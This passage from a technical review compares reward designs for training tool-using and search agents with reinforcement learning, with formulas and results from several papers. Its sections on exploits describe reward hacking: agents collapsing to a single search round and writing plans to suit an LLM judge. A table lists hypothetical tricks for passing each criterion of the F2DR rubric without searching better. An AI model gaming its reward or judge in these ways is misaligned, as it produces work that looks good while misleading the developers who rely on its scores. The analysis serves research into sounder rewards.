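Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025), in *ToolRL*, give partial credit for tool names, parameter names and parameter values. Training covers one step of a task at a time. Let N be the set of tool names in a step and K the set of parameter names in a call, with subscripts for the reference (G) and the agent's prediction (P):

name score = |N_G ∩ N_P| / |N_G ∪ N_P|

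parameter score = the sum of |K_G ∩ K_P| / |K_G ∪ K_P| over the reference calls

value score = the number of reference parameters with exactly the right value

reward = 6 × (name score + parameter score + value score) / S − 3

S is the highest possible total, which is 1 plus the number of reference calls plus the number of reference parameters. If there are several calls, a program pairs them to give the highest total. The reward runs from −3 to 3, and a correctly formatted output earns one more point.

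The Lisbon agent's email search has the right tool name, three of the four parameter names and three correct values:

reward = 6 × (1 + 3/4 + 3) / (1 + 1 + 4) − 3 = 1.75

Its document search has the right tool and both parameter names, but the reworded query doesn't match exactly:

reward = 6 × (1 + 1 + 1) / (1 + 1 + 2) − 3 = 1.50

The harmless rewording therefore lowers the score more than the missing end date does. An agent trained on this reward would learn to copy the wording of the reference queries, which is a poor way to search.

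Qian and colleagues trained four small models on 4,000 examples and tested their tool calls on BFCL. They also gave the models a web search tool and tested their final answers on Bamboogle, whose questions require combining facts.

| Model | BFCL, before and after | Bamboogle accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 19.4% → 46.2% | 20.8% → 44.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 33.0% → 53.0% | 52.0% → 60.0% |
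| Qwen2.5-7B | 42.0% → 58.4% | 69.6% → 72.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 22.1% → 44.1% | 34.4% → 52.0% |

Training on calls alone made all four models' answers more accurate, but the largest model's call score rose 16 points while its answer score rose only 2.4. Some of the smallest model's gain may come from learning to make calls at all, since it averaged only 0.61 searches per question before training.

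*How Many Tools Should an LLM Agent See?* (2026) cites ToolRL as evidence that rewarding only the outcome gives too little guidance. But ToolRL's main experiments compare its method with supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples, and with a different reinforcement learning algorithm. Neither comparison shows how well an answer-only reward would have worked.

### Rewarding multi-round search

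Mei, Yang and Chen (2025), in *AI-SearchPlanner*, do have a comparison with answer-only training. They train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to plan searches, while a larger model, Qwen3-32B, writes the answers and isn't trained. The planner's reward has two main parts:

outcome reward = 0.5 + A − 0.5 × B

process reward = a rating of the search trajectory from 0 to 0.5

A is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. B is 1 if the larger model could answer correctly without searching or after one simple search. The planner therefore earns the most for questions that need planning. Qwen3-32B also supplies the process rating.

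| Reward | Single-fact questions | Questions combining facts | Average over seven datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome only | 68.5% | 51.5% | 58.8% |
| Outcome and process | 67.1% | 54.2% | 59.7% |

The process reward improved results on questions that combine several facts and slightly worsened them on simple ones, which makes sense because simple questions need little planning. But the overall gain was only 0.9 points, so another training run might reverse it.

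Yu and colleagues separate the two rewards more clearly. Their LLM judge scores an agent's first plan on six qualities, including whether it covers every part of the question and uses suitable sources. They trained a 30-billion-parameter agent on plan scores alone, on answers alone, or on plan scores first and answers second. These are the results on BrowseComp:

| Training reward | Coverage score | Goal alignment score | Answer accuracy |
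|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 36.0 | 61.2 | 44.0% |
| Plan scores only | 48.2 | 67.2 | 42.0% |
| Plan scores, then answers | 50.2 | 67.0 | 46.0% |

Training on plan scores alone produced higher-rated plans but less accurate answers than training on answers. The accuracy gap was wider when the agent had three attempts at each question, with 57.0% solved after training on plan scores and 65.0% after training on answers. Training on plan scores may have taught the agent to write plans that the judge rates highly but that are no better, or the agent may have written better plans without learning to carry them out.

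### F²DR's pass-or-fail rubric

*F2DR* (Xiong, Ding and colleagues, 2026) proposes a reward for agents that organize their searches as a graph of sub-tasks. A judge gives the search trajectory a pass or fail on six criteria. The last column gives hypothetical ways for an agent to pass without searching any better.

| Criterion | What it requires | A possible trick |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | The reasoning identifies all the user's needs | Restate the question at length |
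| Atomic searches | Each search phrase covers one thing | Split a good query into several narrow ones |
| Consistency | Every gap in the reasoning has a matching task | Mention only gaps that already have a task |
| Gap resolution | Each task fills a gap, without repetition | Describe every search as filling a new gap |
| Coverage | The plan covers everything the answer needs | Add searches on side topics |
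| New information | Each round adds something new | Change a few keywords each time |

The full reward also covers the retrieved content and the final answer. Xiong and colleagues haven't trained an agent with it, so there is no comparison with answer-only training. They tested whether judges using the rubric picked the better search run in each of 1,070 pairs. Removing the trajectory criteria lowered DeepSeek-R1's accuracy from 85.8% to 78.4%, but Claude 4.5 Sonnet's only from 68.9% to 67.9%. DeepSeek-R1 had helped choose the preferred run in each pair, so its high score isn't independent evidence.

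Some of the judges would make poor sources of reward. DeepSeek-V3 gave the better trajectories an average score of 0.968 and the worse ones 0.961. If nearly every attempt gets full marks, the scores give GRPO little to train on. GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the scores, so when that is small, an occasional arbitrary deduction can become a strong training signal.

### Exploits seen in training

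**Searching too little.** Mei and colleagues also trained planners with an extra reward for using fewer rounds and queries. A very small weight on this reward cut the average number of search rounds from 2.26 to 1.89 and raised accuracy from 59.7% to 60.6%. With a larger weight, the planner searched for exactly one round on every dataset, and accuracy fell to 51.0%.

Rewarding the process may not prevent this collapse. Another planner was trained with the process reward and a plain reward for correct answers, without the comparison to simpler methods. Its accuracy on all seven datasets was within a percentage point of that of a planner that had collapsed to one round, so it probably collapsed too.

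In one experiment, Qian and colleagues added a reward for longer reasoning. The Qwen models wrote more, but their BFCL scores fell. The smallest model's score fell from 46.2% to 33.2%, and the share of cases in which it correctly declined to use irrelevant tools fell from 56.4% to 4.5%.

**Fitting the references.** Qian and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on reference calls before reinforcement learning earned higher training rewards but did worse on new tests. Qwen2.5-3B scored 46.4% on BFCL with this fine-tuning and 53.0% without it. The models probably learned habits specific to the training data, though these results aren't direct evidence that they copied the references' style.

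### Exploits with less evidence

ToolRL's formula partly discourages agents from making extra calls to raise recall, because calling an unneeded tool lowers the name score. But it doesn't penalize extra calls to the right tool, so an agent unsure of the dates could send five versions of the email search at once and get credit for the best one. There is no sign that the trained models learned this, since they averaged between 0.9 and 1.6 searches per question on Bamboogle.

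An agent can also exploit the score in the opposite way, by making only the safest call to keep its precision high. The one-round planners behaved similarly, but they were rewarded for low cost rather than precision.

It is harder to prove that a model is writing plans to suit the judge, because a plan that scores higher may also be better. Sun and colleagues asked six models to revise their own whole plans. Plan correctness rose by an average of 3.4 points when the models were told only to look for problems, and by 21.7 points when they were also given the judge's list of error types. The researchers didn't run these plans, so the larger gain could come from better planning or from knowing how the plans would be scored. Running both sets of plans would help show which.

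### Combining process and outcome rewards

The usual remedy is to reward the answer as well as the trajectory. The best evidence comes from Yu and colleagues, who compared their two-stage training, which combines both rewards, with answer-only training for three model sizes on four benchmarks. Two-stage training gave higher accuracy in all 12 comparisons, by 0.6 to 6.3 points. Splitting the training into two stages doesn't fully explain the gain, because the largest model scored 43.3% on BrowseComp when both stages used answer rewards and 46.0% when the first stage used plan scores.

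Adding the rewards together is less reliable. In *Visual Reasoning through Tool-supervised Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains models to use image tools, adding a tool reward that depended on the answer gave mixed results. Training in stages gave the highest accuracy on nearly all the benchmarks.

The relative size of the rewards also matters. In AI-SearchPlanner, a correct answer earns one point more than a wrong answer to the same question, while the process rating adds at most half a point. Without the extra reward for low cost, a well-formatted attempt with the right answer always scores higher than one with the wrong answer, whatever their process ratings. But if every attempt at a hard question fails, training favors attempts based on the process rating alone, so the agent can still learn to get high ratings from the judge without answering correctly on the questions it finds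 hardest.
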